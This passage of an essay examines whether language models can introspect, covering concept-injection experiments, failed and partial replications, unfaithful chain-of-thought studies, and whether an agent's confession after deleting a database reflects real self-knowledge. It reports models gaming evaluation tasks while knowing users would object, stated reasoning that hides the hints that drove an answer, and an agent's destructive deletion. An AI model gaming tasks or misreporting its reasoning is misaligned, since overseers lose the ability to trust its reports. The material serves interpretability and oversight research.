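The "bread" experiment resembles practical knowledge in one respect, because the model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared, not just on the word itself. When the model called "bread" an accident, it also treated the mismatch as a mistake in what it had said, much as the wrong item in the bag of Anscombe's shopper is a mistake in what he bought.

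However, the pattern the researchers added had no part in producing the word "bread". Suppose a man has been thinking about opening a window, and then finds it open. He may believe that he opened it, but if his wife did, his belief is false, and his earlier thought doesn't make it practical knowledge. For Anscombe, an agent's knowledge is part of what makes the action happen. The model that accepted "bread" had only a state that matched somebody else's act.

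In normal use, nobody fills in the model's reply, so the state that produces a word and the state the model checks later could be the same one. That would be closer to practical knowledge, but it would still be a judgement about something that had already happened. For an agent with access to a live database, it is more useful to ask whether it knows what it is doing before it runs a command. Claude 3.5 Haiku did plan its rhyme beforehand, but the experiment did not test whether it could report the plan.

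### Noticing an inserted thought

The best-known success rate in Anthropic's study, about 20%, comes from another experiment. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. The model then had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. To pass when a thought was injected, it had to report detecting something before it mentioned the word, and it had to name the thought correctly.

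Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, which Lindsey found by trying many combinations. The rate is lower at less favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Its failures were often strange. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

The injection might simply have made the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" more often. But the model had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested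 that it had noticed the injected concept.

Researchers have since tried the experiment on models whose weights are public, with mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify it. When they guessed, the models tended to choose common, concrete words such as "apple".

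Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, offer one reason why some attempts fail. Their Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A model that detects 0.3% of injections has about a 30% chance of detecting none in 400 trials (0.997⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). Llama could therefore have a similar ability despite its null result, though nobody has shown that it does.

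The Qwen model could also identify the injected concept to some extent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and measured how much information the model's answers gave about which one it was. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The answers gave 0.61 bits at first and 1.05 bits with the more helpful prompt, which is well above zero but much closer to a vague impression than to clear knowledge.

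*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how models detect the injection. Early layers pick up evidence of it, which suppresses features in later layers that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Detection improved when the researchers removed activity connected with refusing requests. They also report that base models lack the ability and that it emerges in later training. This makes a general bias toward "yes" a less likely explanation, though the researchers warn that the same mechanism may not operate in ordinary conversations.

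### An inserted thought or just something odd?

Even a real detection may not be a detection of an altered internal state. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was also an unusual trial, so a model that noticed only that something was odd could have passed the first part of the test. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial to separate the two. They left the model's activity alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The two explanations then predict different answers:

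| Trial | If the model can detect an altered internal state | If it only notices that something is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Reports nothing | Reports nothing |
| Researchers add a pattern to its activity | Reports an injection | Reports an injection |
| The prompt says it is obsessed with a concept | Reports no injection | Often reports an injection |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well when the only options were an injection or nothing, but they also misclassified many of the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added the prompt as a possible cause, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also mostly passed the two-option test, but it failed the three-option one.

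These results weaken the claim that models can specifically detect interference with their internal states. They don't show that the models were unaware of those states, because a prompt about an obsession can also change a model's internal activity. Similarly, a woman can know that she has a tune in her head without being able to say whether she heard it in a shop or it came to her by itself. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could represent its own states without knowing where they came from.

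For introspection in their strong sense, they also require the model to have a state that is *about* another of its states, as the thought "I am guessing" is about a guess. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold, and be right every time, without representing anything about itself. Lindsey also includes a state about another state in his definition of introspection, and says that his experiments give only indirect evidence of it.

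Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models from the original study, because outsiders have no access to their activations. A commenter on the failed Llama replication offered another explanation, that the effect comes from changes in the models' uncertainty and from information leaking through the context. The commenter cited *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on several open models, as evidence. Another participant replied that the decisive test would have to use Claude, and that only someone at Anthropic could run it.

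### Does it know that it is breaking the rules?

METR reported in 2025 that some models gamed tasks in its tests, getting high scores without doing the work. When METR asked them about this, the models said it was not what users wanted. So they did not game the tasks simply because they couldn't understand the request.

This ability differs from the one in the "bread" experiment. A model can judge that work breaks the rules by reading the work and the instructions, and it could judge someone else's work the same way. As with the PocketOS confession, if a second model could give the same answer from the record, the answer shows that the model understands the task, but not that it has special insight into itself.

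The timing of the question also matters. Asking a model after it has gamed a task may prompt a judgement that played no part in the act, so asking just beforehand would be more informative. But even a correct answer beforehand would be a poor guide to what the model will do, since a model that can say why users would object to a shortcut may still take it when a test rewards it.

### Does the stated reasoning match the real process?

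A model's explanation can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. The researchers who found the plan for the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how it adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is how people usually explain addition in the text it was trained on.

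Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer can affect the answer, but it can still leave out something that influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern, and instead gave other reasons for choosing A.

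Newer models trained to reason at length have the same problem. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. So if the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, a reader can't conclude that the factor had no influence. These figures don't mean that most of the reasoning was false, because the rest of it may still have contributed to the answer.

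People also give false explanations of their own behavior. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose whichever pair of stockings was on the far right of a table. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, although all the pairs were identical. A model's false explanations are a good reason not to rely on its account when working out why a database is missing, but since people give them too, they don't show that the model lacks a mind.

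### Imitation and evidence

Language models are trained on many descriptions of people introspecting, so they can produce convincing self-reports whether or not they can introspect. A model's fluent account of its feelings is therefore not evidence that it can. In the injection experiments, for instance, Claude Opus 4.1 compared one injected thought to a whisper, but nothing in the experiment could confirm that detail.

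The objection is weaker against experiments that change a model's internal state without changing the text. If the model were only producing what a person would say in that conversation, its answer should stay the same, but in the "bread" experiment it changed. Imitation can explain why the model apologises as a person would, and why it makes up an explanation involving a short story, but not why it apologises in only one of the two runs.

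Some internal states can therefore influence what a model reports about itself. It is unclear how general this is. Lindsey suspects that there are several narrow mechanisms, partly because detecting injected thoughts and disowning inserted words depended on different layers. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a shared internal store of content that a model can report. A shared store would help explain how a model can answer many different questions about the same state. The answers could still be inaccurate, because separate mechanisms could read the store badly or leave out the state that caused the behaviour.

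Fenoglio argues that even reliable self-reports would not amount to commitments. But someone investigating a deleted database only needs a report from the agent that would have been different if the cause had been different.

Nobody has shown this for an agent during a real job. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts, and they point out that an agent's context mixes its own words with files, search results and messages from other programs. An agent can confuse these sources badly, as Flux did when it took its own chat messages for those of a second copy. To test a confession like the one at PocketOS, researchers could replay the session and alter the agent's internal states just before the deletion to encode that it had checked the volume. If the agent still wrote "I guessed", it would be getting that from the log.
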